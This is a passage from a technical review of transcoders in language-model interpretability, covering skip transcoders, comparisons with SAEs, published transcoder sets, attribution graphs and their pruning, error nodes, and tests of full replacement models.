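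Paulo and colleagues justify the linear path by a limit on what a few active features can do. Let $e_i$ be the encoder vector of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder vector. If the input changes by a small amount $\delta$ and the same $k$ features stay active, the output of the sparse part changes by

$$\sum_{i \text{ active}} \left(e_i \cdot \delta\right) d_i .$$

This sum can respond to at most $k$ independent directions of $\delta$. The residual stream of Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 dimensions, so with 50 active features there are at least 2,510 independent directions in which a small change has no effect on the transcoder's output. The real MLP and $W_{\text{skip}}$ may each respond to all of them.

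Paulo and colleagues found that skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error and features that were no less interpretable. McDougall and colleagues also found lower error at a given L0 on the Gemma 3 models. They also see an advantage in letting the linear path handle anything the MLP merely carries forward or rotates from an earlier layer, because the features can then represent what is new at this layer.

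In the joint review, the skip version also lowered the error on GPT-2, but its features didn't account for more of the network's computation when the researchers traced how features in different layers affect each other. The researchers suspect that the linear path carries the errors of earlier surrogates into later layers. The skip version did have some advantage on a small Llama model. Another drawback is that $W_{\text{skip}}$ is a dense matrix with no features to label. If the linear path computes what the features would otherwise have computed, the error can fall while less of the MLP's output has a readable explanation.

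### Transcoder features against SAE features

In an early comparison in 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues rated the interpretability of 50 features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the MLP's inputs, without knowing which were which. The features came from layer 15 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. They judged 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's interpretable. With samples of this size, the difference has a standard error of about four features, so a gap of three could easily be chance. The result supports their claim that transcoders are at least on par with SAEs, but does not show that they are better. Paulo and colleagues later compared the two on the same model and data, and found transcoder features significantly more interpretable.

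Ratings like these can't show whether a feature corresponds to anything in the network, because a surrogate could have readable features that the MLP doesn't use. To check for that, researchers need a network whose true features they already know.

*Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) provides a five-layer language model trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute on any token, so the MLP's output is always a sum of at most eight known vectors, one per active neuron, each scaled by that neuron's activation.

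The neurons also seem to be interpretable. In an automated test, GPT-4o-mini described what each of 100 neurons responded to, then used only that description to judge whether the neuron would be active on new text. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the neurons of an ordinary model that predicts text about equally well, and 50% for guessing.

The experiment fitted a transcoder and an SAE to the MLP of one middle layer. Both had 8,192 features and used TopK with $K = 8$, which matches the real MLP. Unlike the SAE in the Pythia comparison, this one took the MLP's output as input and reconstructed it. The transcoder's normalised squared error was 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the SAE.

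To score how well each method recovered the true features, the experiment took the vector $v_i$ that each true neuron adds to the stream and found the most similar of the surrogate's decoder vectors $r_j$. It then averaged the similarities:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos\left(v_i, r_j\right).$$

The experimenters repeated the comparison with other settings, using three random seeds for each. One of these settings, Matryoshka training, also requires shorter portions of the feature list to reconstruct the target on their own.

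| Setting | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | Similarity, transcoder | Similarity, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $K = 4$ | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, $K = 8$ | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, $K = 16$ | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, $K = 8$ | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, $K = 8$ | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder did better in every row. The stream in this model has only 256 dimensions, so even the best match among 8,192 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.24. The transcoder's output vectors had an average similarity of 0.709 to the true ones, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. It therefore reproduced the MLP's output almost perfectly even though its vectors were, on average, still quite far from the true ones. Its encoder vectors matched the true input vectors less well, at 0.564,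 so it recovered what a neuron writes to the stream better than what activates it.

### Why imitating the function helps

The result is surprising at first because the SAE's task seems easier. Its input is the vector it has to reconstruct, while the transcoder has to predict that vector from a different one. Every output in this testbed is also a sparse sum of fixed vectors, which is the structure SAEs are designed for, so the SAE could have used the true vectors as its decoder.

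Suppose three neurons in an MLP write the vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. If only the third is active, with strength 1, the MLP's output is $(0.6, 0.8)$. If only the first two are active, with strengths 0.6 and 0.8, the output is the same. An SAE that receives only the output has to describe both cases identically, and the pressure for sparsity favours a description with one feature, which is wrong whenever the first two neurons produced the output. A transcoder receives the MLP's input, which differs between the two cases, so it can use different features for them.

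The transcoder's decoder vectors must also add up to the right output, while a simple function of the input must activate each feature at the right times. A vector that only helps describe outputs will often fail the second condition. *Sparse Transformer* offers a similar explanation, that an SAE can reach a low error with features that fit the geometry of the outputs but don't match the mechanism.

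One objection is that the transcoder was bound to win because it has the same form as the MLP it copied, so it could reach zero error by copying the MLP's weights. *Sparse Transformer* answers that the transcoder also won in the other settings in the table, none of which selects neurons exactly as the MLP does. This is only a partial answer, because in all these settings each feature still takes one reading of the input, like the testbed's neurons but unlike gated neurons. The surrogates also had exactly as many features as there were true ones, a number nobody knows for an ordinary model.

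The testbed's MLP was also unusually easy to decompose, since its neurons were already sparse and separate. Ordinary MLPs may be more like the compressed copy that the same experimenters trained, with an eighth as many neurons and no limit on how many could be active. About 150 of the original neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical neuron in the copy represented, by their measure of how strongly neurons in the two networks are associated. A transcoder for an ordinary MLP probably has to undo similar mixing. The testbed is good evidence that imitating the function is the better training target, but the size of the advantage may differ for ordinary MLPs.

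Shabalin and Piotrowski question the choice of target. They suggest that SAEs trained on MLP outputs may be a more promising way to trace how one feature influences another, using fewer resources, but they didn't test this in detail.

### Which transcoders are available

Training a transcoder for every layer takes a lot of compute. A transcoder with 262,144 features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B has about 1.3 billion weights, compared with about 79 million in the MLP it stands in for, and the model has 34 layers. Researchers without enough compute can download published sets.

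The most extensive collection of transcoders is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 19 December 2025. It covers the five Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders with about 16,000 and 262,000 features for every layer, with a target L0 of 10 or 100. Four layers in each model have more options, including a width of about 65,000 features and target L0s of 10, 50 and 150. All the transcoders come with and without the linear path.

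Other sets exist for the Qwen and Llama families. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which describes a software package for tracing features through a network, lists per-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and for Llama 3.2 1B. It also lists a set for the older Gemma 2 2B that comes from the first Gemma Scope release. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured L0 for many of these sets on web text, at a layer about two thirds of the way through each model:

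| Model | Activation function | Features per layer | Measured L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B to 27B, "small" L0 | JumpReLU | 262,000 | 41–47 |
| Gemma 3 1B and 4B, "large" L0 | JumpReLU | 262,000 | 148–154 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B to 14B | JumpReLU | 164,000 | 19–56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TopK | 32,000 or 131,000 | 52–53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, with linear path | TopK | 131,000 | 32 |

A typical L0 is therefore a few dozen, out of a hundred thousand features or more. In the Qwen sets, L0 rises steadily with model size. For Qwen 3 4B, Neuronpedia's *10-TRANSCODER-HP* page gives the width as 163,840 features, or 64 per dimension of the residual stream.

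The labels on these sets can be a poor guide to their sparsity. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page defines a "small" L0 as a target of 10 to 20, but the "small" transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured had two to four times that many active features. A transcoder with more active features will usually have a lower error, so a fair comparison of two sets requires knowing their measured L0.

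Shabalin and Piotrowski also advise against transcoders with fewer than four features per MLP neuron. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B set has just over two, and the narrowest transcoders for Gemma 3 4B have fewer than two. The advice is especially hard to follow for mixture-of-experts models, which have many small MLPs in each layer and use only a few of them on each token. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has about 132,000 neurons per layer, so each layer's transcoder would need more than half a million features. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend not using transcoders at all for such models. All the per-layer sets described here are for dense models, but most of the strongest open models now use mixtures of experts.

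## How are the surrogates of separate layers joined to explain one output?

A transcoder describes what one MLP does with its input. To explain why a network predicted a particular word, researchers also need to know which earlier features activated which later ones, and which features raised the word's score. They can work this out because the residual stream is a sum, to which each active feature adds a multiple of its decoder vector. A feature in a later layer reads that sum with its encoder vector.

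### What one feature contributes to another

Take a feature $j$ in the transcoder of some later layer, with encoder vector $e_j$ and bias $b_j$. Its pre-activation, the score that goes into its activation function, is

$$h_j = e_j \cdot x + b_j .$$

The stream $x$ is a sum, so $h_j$ splits into one dot product for the token's embedding and one for each earlier attention head and MLP. If an earlier layer's transcoder is accurate, its output can stand in for the output of that layer's MLP. Leaving out the constant decoder bias, the MLP's part of $h_j$ is then

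$$e_j \cdot \text{MLP}(x') \approx e_j \cdot \sum_i f_i\, d_i = \sum_i f_i \left(d_i \cdot e_j\right),$$

where $x'$ is the earlier MLP's input, $f_i$ is the activation of the earlier feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder vector. Feature $i$ therefore contributes $f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$. As Dunefsky and colleagues point out, the first factor depends on the input, while the second depends only on the trained weights and is the same for every input.

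SAEs on either side of an MLP don't allow this split. Suppose feature $i$ describes the stream before the MLP, feature $j$ describes it afterwards, and $y$ is the MLP's output. The usual estimate of what $i$ contributes to $j$ through the MLP is

$$f_i\, \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial f_i} = f_i\, \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial y}\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i}.$$

The last factor is the slope of the MLP, which changes with the input. For example, if a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ and $a = 0.5$, a small increase in $a$ raises the neuron's activation when $b = 1$ but does nothing when $b = 0$. The effect of $a$ therefore depends on $b$, and an MLP has thousands of neurons like this. Averaging the slope over many inputs gives a single number, but that number does not describe what happened on any particular input.

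With transcoders, the nonlinearity sits inside each feature. Only additions lie between one feature's output and the next feature's input, apart from attention and normalisation. An attention head multiplies the vectors it moves by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ and by an attention weight $w$. A feature on the earlier token contributes

$$f_i\, w \left(e_j \cdot W_{OV}\, d_i\right).$$

The attention weight $w$ depends on the input in a complicated way, so Dunefsky and colleagues treat it as a constant. The formula therefore accounts for what a head moved from a token, but not for why the head attended to that token.

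The fixed factor can be informative on its own. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to find which tokens would directly activate the feature most. They tested the approach by trying to infer what activates features in GPT-2 small without reading any of the activating text. For one feature in layer 8, the strongest contributions came from earlier features for a semicolon, a year, a surname and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature was active on semicolons in academic citations, and examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" confirmed this.

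### An early case: "greater than" in GPT-2 small

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues applied the formula to a behaviour that others had studied neuron by neuron. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small assigns higher probability to two-digit endings above 37. The earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 10 was important for this behaviour.

Dunefsky and colleagues started from the output and looked for the features that contributed most to it, then for the features that contributed most to those, keeping only the strongest at each step. This led to features in layer 10, which received their input from earlier features through one attention head in layer 9. They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked out the layer 10 features whose activations varied most.

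The three most variable layer 10 features each responded to years in a certain range and raised the scores of later years. Consistent with this, the fixed weights connected them most strongly, through the same attention head, to layer 0 features that responded to two-digit numbers. This match is unlikely to be chance, since only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

To check the account, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the layer 10 MLP with its transcoder, set all but the $k$ most variable features to zero, and measured how strongly the model still preferred later years to earlier ones. They did the same with the MLP's neurons. With fewer than 24 features, the transcoder did better than the MLP with the same number of neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. This feature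 raised all the year tokens about equally. They also showed the results with it removed.

The test shows that a few transcoder features are enough to produce most of the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about whether the MLP works the same way, because the features were removed from the transcoder, not the MLP. The full transcoder also performed worse than the original MLP, and the researchers removed the troublesome feature only after seeing the result. They conclude only that the MLP may work approximately this way.

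### Building an attribution graph

The 2024 method ignored whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues added these errors to the account in March 2025 and recorded all the contributions on one prompt in an attribution graph. They used cross-layer transcoders, but the procedure also works with per-layer ones, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses for the Qwen 3 models. It has six steps:

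1. Run the original network on the prompt. Record every MLP's input and output, every attention pattern (the weights $w$ of each head) and every number by which normalisation divides a vector.
2. Give each transcoder the recorded input of its MLP, to find the features that are active on each token.
3. Subtract each transcoder's output from the true MLP output, and add the difference back as a constant vector. Each of these vectors becomes an error node.
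4. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their recorded values.
5. Compute the edges, which are the direct contributions of each node to every later node.
6. Prune the nodes and edges that matter least to the output.

Steps 2 to 4 produce what Ameisen and colleagues call a local replacement model. Its outputs match the original model's exactly, but only on this prompt, because the errors and frozen values are specific to it. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to image-generating diffusion models, separates the transcoder's constant decoder bias from the error, so an error node contains only what the transcoder failed to capture.

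After step 4, the features' activation functions are the only nonlinearities left. Each pre-activation is exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier nodes, plus constants. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \; e_t \cdot \left(J_{s \to t}\, d_s\right),$$

where the matrix $J_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. On the direct route through the stream, the matrix just copies the vector, apart from normalisation, which gives the earlier formula. For an error node or a token's embedding, the node's own vector takes the place of $f_s d_s$. If the target is an output token, the vector that reads the stream is the token's unembedding vector minus the average over the vocabulary. The subtraction removes anything that raises all the scores equally, which wouldn't change the probabilities.

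Here is one feature with four incoming edges, with all biases set to zero:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Share of absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature P | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Feature Q | 3.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 30% |
| Error node | – | – | 0.3 | 15% |
| Token embedding | – | – | 0.1 | 5% |

The contributions add up to a pre-activation of 0.8, so the activation after ReLU is also 0.8. Based on the table, turning off Q should raise the pre-activation to 1.4, while turning off P should lower it to −0.2, which would make the feature inactive.

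Software finds these edges by taking the vector a target uses to read the stream and passing it backwards through the frozen network, which gives all the edges into that target at once. In *circuit-tracer*, a paper on the software package of that name, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) start from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer are enough to hold 95% of the probability. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also limits the graph to the 7,500 most influential features. Computing a graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen 3 model and a minute or two for the one with 14 billion parameters.

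### Pruning the graph

Even for a short prompt, a graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output, including influence that passes through other nodes. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all the edges into the same target, as in the last column of the table. If $M$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other node, over paths of any length, is

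$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I .$$

Suppose the feature in the table provides 40% of the input to the predicted token. P then has an influence of $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ on that token through this feature, and any other paths add to it. If the graph includes several possible output tokens, their probabilities serve as weights.

The algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence, and then keeps the edges that account for 98% of the influence that remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the 80% threshold left 55 nodes, and a 95% threshold left 236. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and chose them to keep the graphs readable. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops every edge below a fixed size. This is easier,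 but it can keep a strong edge into a feature that hardly affects the output.

Because the ranking uses absolute values, a feature that works against the predicted word can rank as highly as one that supports it. Pruning can also keep two large contributions that cancel each other out.

Training for sparsity and pruning afterwards both make a graph smaller, but relying on only one works badly. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a transcoder should have five to ten times as many active features as the researcher wants in the final graph. Pruning can then remove the features that matter least on the prompt.

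Researchers must still interpret the remaining features, which they do by labeling them from the text that activates them and grouping those that play the same role. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a graph for Qwen 3 14B completing a rhyming couplet contained features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. Similar features near the end of the second line then raised the score of a rhyming word.

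A graph like this is a hypothesis about the original network, so it needs testing there. The experimenters multiplied the activations of the rhyme features by −3 and added features for a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. This is good evidence that the features affect the rhyme. However, the experimenters found these strengths by manual search, and we can't infer from such large changes how much the features matter at their normal strength.

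In a broader check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues turned off each feature in turn in the original network and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. Some of this agreement is almost automatic, because they kept attention frozen and a direct edge is the dot product of a decoder and an encoder vector. Effects that pass through several features are a more informative test of the graph's predictions.

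### Error nodes and what they do

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't explain the 0.3 of the pre-activation that comes from an error node in the table. If the feature had a JumpReLU threshold of 0.6, it would be inactive without the error node, since the other contributions add up to only 0.5, and the graph would not explain why the feature was active at all.

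Sometimes the errors hide nearly everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a request to write malware that was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Features related to refusal were active where the model's reply began, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The text was unlike most of the transcoder's training data, which probably made the reconstructions poor. Safety researchers often most want to understand unusual prompts like this. Lindsey and colleagues also report that many other graphs have too many error nodes to trace the important steps, and the problem tends to be worse with per-layer transcoders than with cross-layer ones.

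An error could consist of features that the surrogate hasn't learned, or of mistakes that the surrogate introduces. For example, if a transcoder writes a vector that the MLP never wrote, the error node has to contain the opposite vector to cancel it. The graph then shows two strong, opposing edges, neither of which corresponds to anything in the network.

The best evidence on what errors contain comes from SAEs. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear map from the original activation vector could predict about half of the error vector, and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs also had high error in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. The paper suggests that the half that can't be predicted linearly may be a different kind of error, partly introduced by the SAE. If the same is true of transcoders, adding more features may not remove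 all of the error.

The errors affect what a network predicts. Replacing an activation vector with its SAE reconstruction changes the next-token probabilities more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. In a circuit of SAE features for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B, removing the residual stream's error nodes eliminated most of the performance, and restoring a small set of later features recovered much of it. This suggests the errors carried information that those features needed. But removing an error also puts the network in a state it would never normally reach, which could account for some of the lost performance.

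Missing information may also explain why interventions on features have to be so strong. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activations, rather than to zero, before the output changed much. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features play the role shown in the graph.

### Features that stayed inactive

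Graphs leave out inactive features because otherwise they would contain millions of nodes. But a network's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. In the table, if Q's activation were 8.0 instead of 3.0, its contribution would be −1.6 and the pre-activation would be −0.2. The feature would then be inactive, so the graph would omit both the feature and the edge from Q that explains why it is inactive.

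Ameisen and colleagues came across this problem when they studied hallucinations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar names. To explain why the model makes something up about an unfamiliar name, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

An inactive feature's pre-activation is a sum of contributions too, so the arithmetic still works, but it is difficult to choose which of tens of millions of inactive features to examine. Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented Michael Batkin, and looked for features that were active on at least one of them. This works well if the researcher already suspects which difference matters. The paper also suggests turning off active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active, which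 would require less guesswork but many more runs.

### Reading the weights without a prompt

Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The fixed weights $d_i \cdot e_j$ seem to give a more general account because they apply to every prompt.

Most of these weights are interference. Because of superposition, the features' vectors can't all be perpendicular, so almost every pair has a nonzero weight. Many of those pairs are never active together, so the weight between them has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that makes an 18-layer model say the name of a game, and found that many of its strongest connections had no clear relation to games. In a larger sample, a substantial proportion of even the largest positive weights joined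 features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Those tokens could be missing rare cases where the features are active together, but the weights alone probably don't show which features affect each other.

One remedy is to study a narrow domain. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, most connections made sense. For instance, features for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 were connected to features for sums ending in 5. The greater-than study may have benefited from a similar restriction, since it included only features that varied on prompts about years.

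The other remedy is to adjust each weight by how the two features behave on real text. Ameisen and colleagues use

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[f_j f_i\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[f_j\right]}\,\left(d_i \cdot e_j\right),$$

which stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the average activation of the earlier feature, weighted by how active the later one is. A weight of 0.5 between features that are never active together becomes 0, while a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.5 if that average is 50.

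With this adjustment, many more of the game feature's strongest connections were interpretable. The drawback, as the second case shows, is that the activation statistics can turn a tiny weight into a major connection almost on their own. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the results therefore depend on the text used to collect those statistics, so the method no longer describes the weights alone. The method also handles suppression badly. If one feature always keeps another inactive, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the connection matters.

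## How well does the network run when every MLP is replaced?

The model behind an attribution graph always gives the original network's output, because it adds each transcoder's error back in. A stricter test leaves out these corrections, so the surrogates alone replace the MLPs and their mistakes can affect the replacement model's predictions. Attention and normalisation normally stay unchanged.

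Surrogates that each fit their own MLP well can still perform poorly together. Each transcoder is usually trained on the true inputs to its MLP. In a replacement model, only the first transcoder still receives such inputs. The inputs to every later transcoder contain errors from the earlier ones, and these errors were absent from its training data.

### How errors build up

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose every surrogate adds an error of size 0.05 to the stream, and every layer multiplies the error that is already there by a factor $g$. The total error after layer $\ell$ is then

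$$E(\ell) = g\,E(\ell - 1) + 0.05, \qquad E(0) = 0 .$$

With $g = 1$ the errors add up, and after 18 layers the total is 0.9. With $g = 0.8$ the layers dampen earlier errors, and the total levels off near 0.25. With $g = 1.2$ the total reaches about 6.4, more than a hundred times the error from one surrogate. Equally accurate surrogates could therefore work well in one network and be useless in another.

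The formula is too pessimistic in treating all the errors as if they pointed in the same direction. If they were perpendicular and $g$ were 1, the total would be $0.05 \times \sqrt{18}$, or about 0.21. But the formula is too optimistic in assuming that the new error stays at 0.05 however distorted the input is. A small change in the input can also push a JumpReLU feature's score across its threshold, making the feature's whole contribution appear or vanish.

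*DifFRACT* reports a case in which a network amplified small errors. The image model FLUX.1[schnell] produces a picture in four denoising steps, each a full run of the network. The experimenters used a local replacement model for one step and the original network for the other three. The local replacement model includes the transcoders' errors, so it should be exact, and only rounding differences remained. They measured the mean squared difference in the final latent (the compressed image that the network works on). It was 0.00008 when they replaced the last step and 0.025, about 300 times as large, when they replaced the first. Each further run of the original network multiplied the squared difference by roughly six to eight. This isn't a measurement of $g$, since each step runs many layers and the rounding differences may not start out equal. But transcoder errors are much larger than rounding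 errors, so this kind of amplification would be a serious problem for a full replacement.

### Three test protocols

Let $x_\ell$ be the input that MLP $\ell$ receives in the original network, and $\hat{x}_\ell$ the vector at the same place in the modified network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, distinguish three ways to test a set of surrogates:

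| Protocol | MLPs replaced | Input to each surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | one at a time | $x_\ell$ |
| Clean-input | all | $x_\ell$ |
| Error-propagating | all | $\hat{x}_\ell$ |

The single-layer protocol measures how well one surrogate works when the rest of the network is unchanged. When the surrogates get clean inputs, their errors still travel along the residual stream to the final output, but they don't affect the input to any other surrogate. The original network must run alongside to supply those inputs, so only the error-propagating protocol tests a network that can run by itself. Attribution graphs also take their features from clean inputs, so a poor result under the error-propagating protocol doesn't directly invalidate a graph.

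If every surrogate computed exactly what its MLP computes, $\hat{x}_\ell$ would equal $x_\ell$ and the protocols would all give the same results. A large gap between their results is therefore a warning sign, even if the surrogates do very well under one protocol.

### Overfitting to the training protocol

Bushnaq and colleagues looked for such gaps in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained per-layer transcoders with 8, 16 or 32 active features per token. The training was end to end, meaning that it minimised the KL divergence between the original network's predictions and those of the network containing the transcoders, without requiring the transcoders to match the MLPs' outputs. Some sets were trained on clean inputs, and others on inputs that included errors from earlier transcoders.

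They then tested the sets under each protocol and measured how much the network's cross-entropy loss rose. A higher loss means the network is worse at predicting the next token. The original network's loss was 2.71.

| Inputs in training | Rise when tested with clean inputs | Rise when tested with errors passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Errors passed on | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |

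Each kind of surrogate set did well under its own training protocol and failed under the other. A rise in loss of 0.18 lowers the probability the network typically assigns to the right token by about a sixth, while a rise of 2.9 divides it by about 18.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a transcoder trained with errors passed on learns both its MLP's function and how to compensate for the errors of earlier transcoders. Suppose the first transcoder always leaves out a vector $v$ that its MLP would have written, and the second adds $v$ whenever its input lacks it. Together they give the right output. With clean inputs, the second transcoder's input already contains $v$, so it doesn't add $v$, and the pair's output is missing $v$ even though the second transcoder's input is more accurate.

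The lack of errors in their training inputs can't fully explain why the sets trained together on clean inputs failed. Other transcoders in the experiment were also trained without such errors, because each was the only surrogate in the network during training. These transcoders raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when tested one at a time, averaged over the layers, and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place. Four times the single-layer figures is 0.52 to 0.76, so in this shallow network their errors did little more than add up. The sets trained together on clean inputs raised the loss far more, by about 3. Training all the transcoders for one shared result probably let them split the computation in a way that worked only when each received a clean input.

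Even with the best replacements in the table, the network performs substantially worse. Judging by its training curve, a rise of 0.13 in loss returns it to its performance after 27% of its training compute, and a rise of 0.31 to its performance after 8%. Bushnaq and colleagues also cite a case in which replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features returned the model to its performance after 10% of its training compute, though such percentages are hard to compare between models.

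The experiment covers one small network, and researchers don't usually train transcoders end to end. The team also used it as a comparison for its own method, which splits the network's weights into parts and raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under every protocol. Still, the gaps between protocols are too large to dismiss, and cross-layer transcoders in the same experiment followed the same pattern. Anyone reporting how well a replacement model performs should state what inputs the surrogates received in training and in testing.

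### Replacements in larger models

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement figures for per-layer transcoders. The paper studies how a language model extracts facts from a conversation, decides whether to add, update, delete or keep a stored note about the user, and later answers questions from the notes. For each of four Qwen 3 models, it compares the original with a replacement model. The two had the same most likely next token on 98.7% of prompts for the models with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and on 97.3% for those with 4 and 8 billion. The KL divergence between their predictions, measured over the top 100 tokens, stayed below 0.003.

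These figures come from 50 prompts for each of the three tasks, so 98.7% means 148 matches out of 150 and 97.3% means 146. The differences between the models could easily be due to chance. More importantly, Mao and colleagues compared only one token per prompt, right after a fixed opening that specifies the kind of answer to give. In the task of choosing what to do with a note, only four commands are valid, so a replacement model could lose much of the information in the original and still output the same command. Mao and colleagues also don't state whether they froze attention at the original model's values, which would have kept errors from changing where the model attends.

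Mao and colleagues use the 98.7% figure to rule out poor transcoders as the reason they found no circuits for extracting facts in the smallest model. The figure is good evidence that the transcoders preserve the model's answers to these prompts, weaker evidence that they preserve the features it uses to reach those answers, and almost no evidence about other text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a replacement model that Anthropic built from cross-layer transcoders chose the original model's top token only about half the time on prompts from the Pile, a broad collection of text. The models and surrogates also differ, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

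Many tokens are easy to predict even in ordinary text, because grammar or repetition leaves little choice. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful baseline by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further. On text written by the reasoning model, the two had the same top token 60.8% of the time, although they behave very differently on hard problems.

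Top-1 agreement is hard to interpret without a baseline on the same text, because it depends on how many tokens are easy. Suppose 60% of tokens are so easy that any reasonable replacement matches the original network on them. An overall agreement of 80% then means that the replacement matches the original on only half of the others. If 95% of tokens are easy, the same success rate on the hard ones gives 97.5% agreement. KL divergence is more informative because it also measures changes in probability that leave the top token the same, but its average still depends on the share of easy tokens, which lower it.

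*DifFRACT* ran a test that was harder in some respects. It replaced 32 MLPs in FLUX.1[schnell], one for image tokens and one for text tokens in each of 16 blocks, and let errors carry through all four denoising steps. Over 512 prompts, the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 with the original model's. This is hard to judge without knowing how similar the latents of unrelated images are. In a sample of ten prompts, the replacement model's images kept the general composition and object placement, but textures, small objects and sharp edges differed.

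The experimenters replaced all 32 MLPs for which they had trained a full set of transcoders, but the 41 blocks after those ran unchanged. These later blocks may have partly corrected the errors from the replacements or amplified them, and the final similarity doesn't show which.

### Training each layer or the whole network

Layerwise training minimises the squared error of each surrogate $T_\ell$ on the clean input of its own MLP. Joint training minimises the sum of these errors over all layers:

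$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\lVert \text{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell) - T_\ell(x_\ell) \right\rVert^2 .$$

For per-layer transcoders with clean inputs, minimizing the sum of the layers' losses is equivalent to training each transcoder separately, because no parameter appears in more than one term. Joint training makes a difference only when the layers share something. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses this sum to train cross-layer transcoders, whose features contribute to the outputs of several layers, and lets the layers share a budget of active features. It first rescales every MLP's inputs and outputs to a standard size so that the layers with the largest outputs don't dominate the sum.

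Neither kind of training accounts for how an error affects the rest of the network. Later layers depend on some directions more than others, so a small error can change the prediction while a larger one has no effect. Lowering the squared error in each layer therefore doesn't always bring the network's predictions closer to the original's, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found in Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and set the rest to zero, which on its own gave a squared error larger than the variance of the MLP's output. They then trained one linear map per layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons. The resulting network had a lower KL divergence from the original than one built from transcoders, although its squared error per layer was still substantially higher. Adding a linear path from the layer's input lowered the squared error but didn't improve the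 KL divergence.

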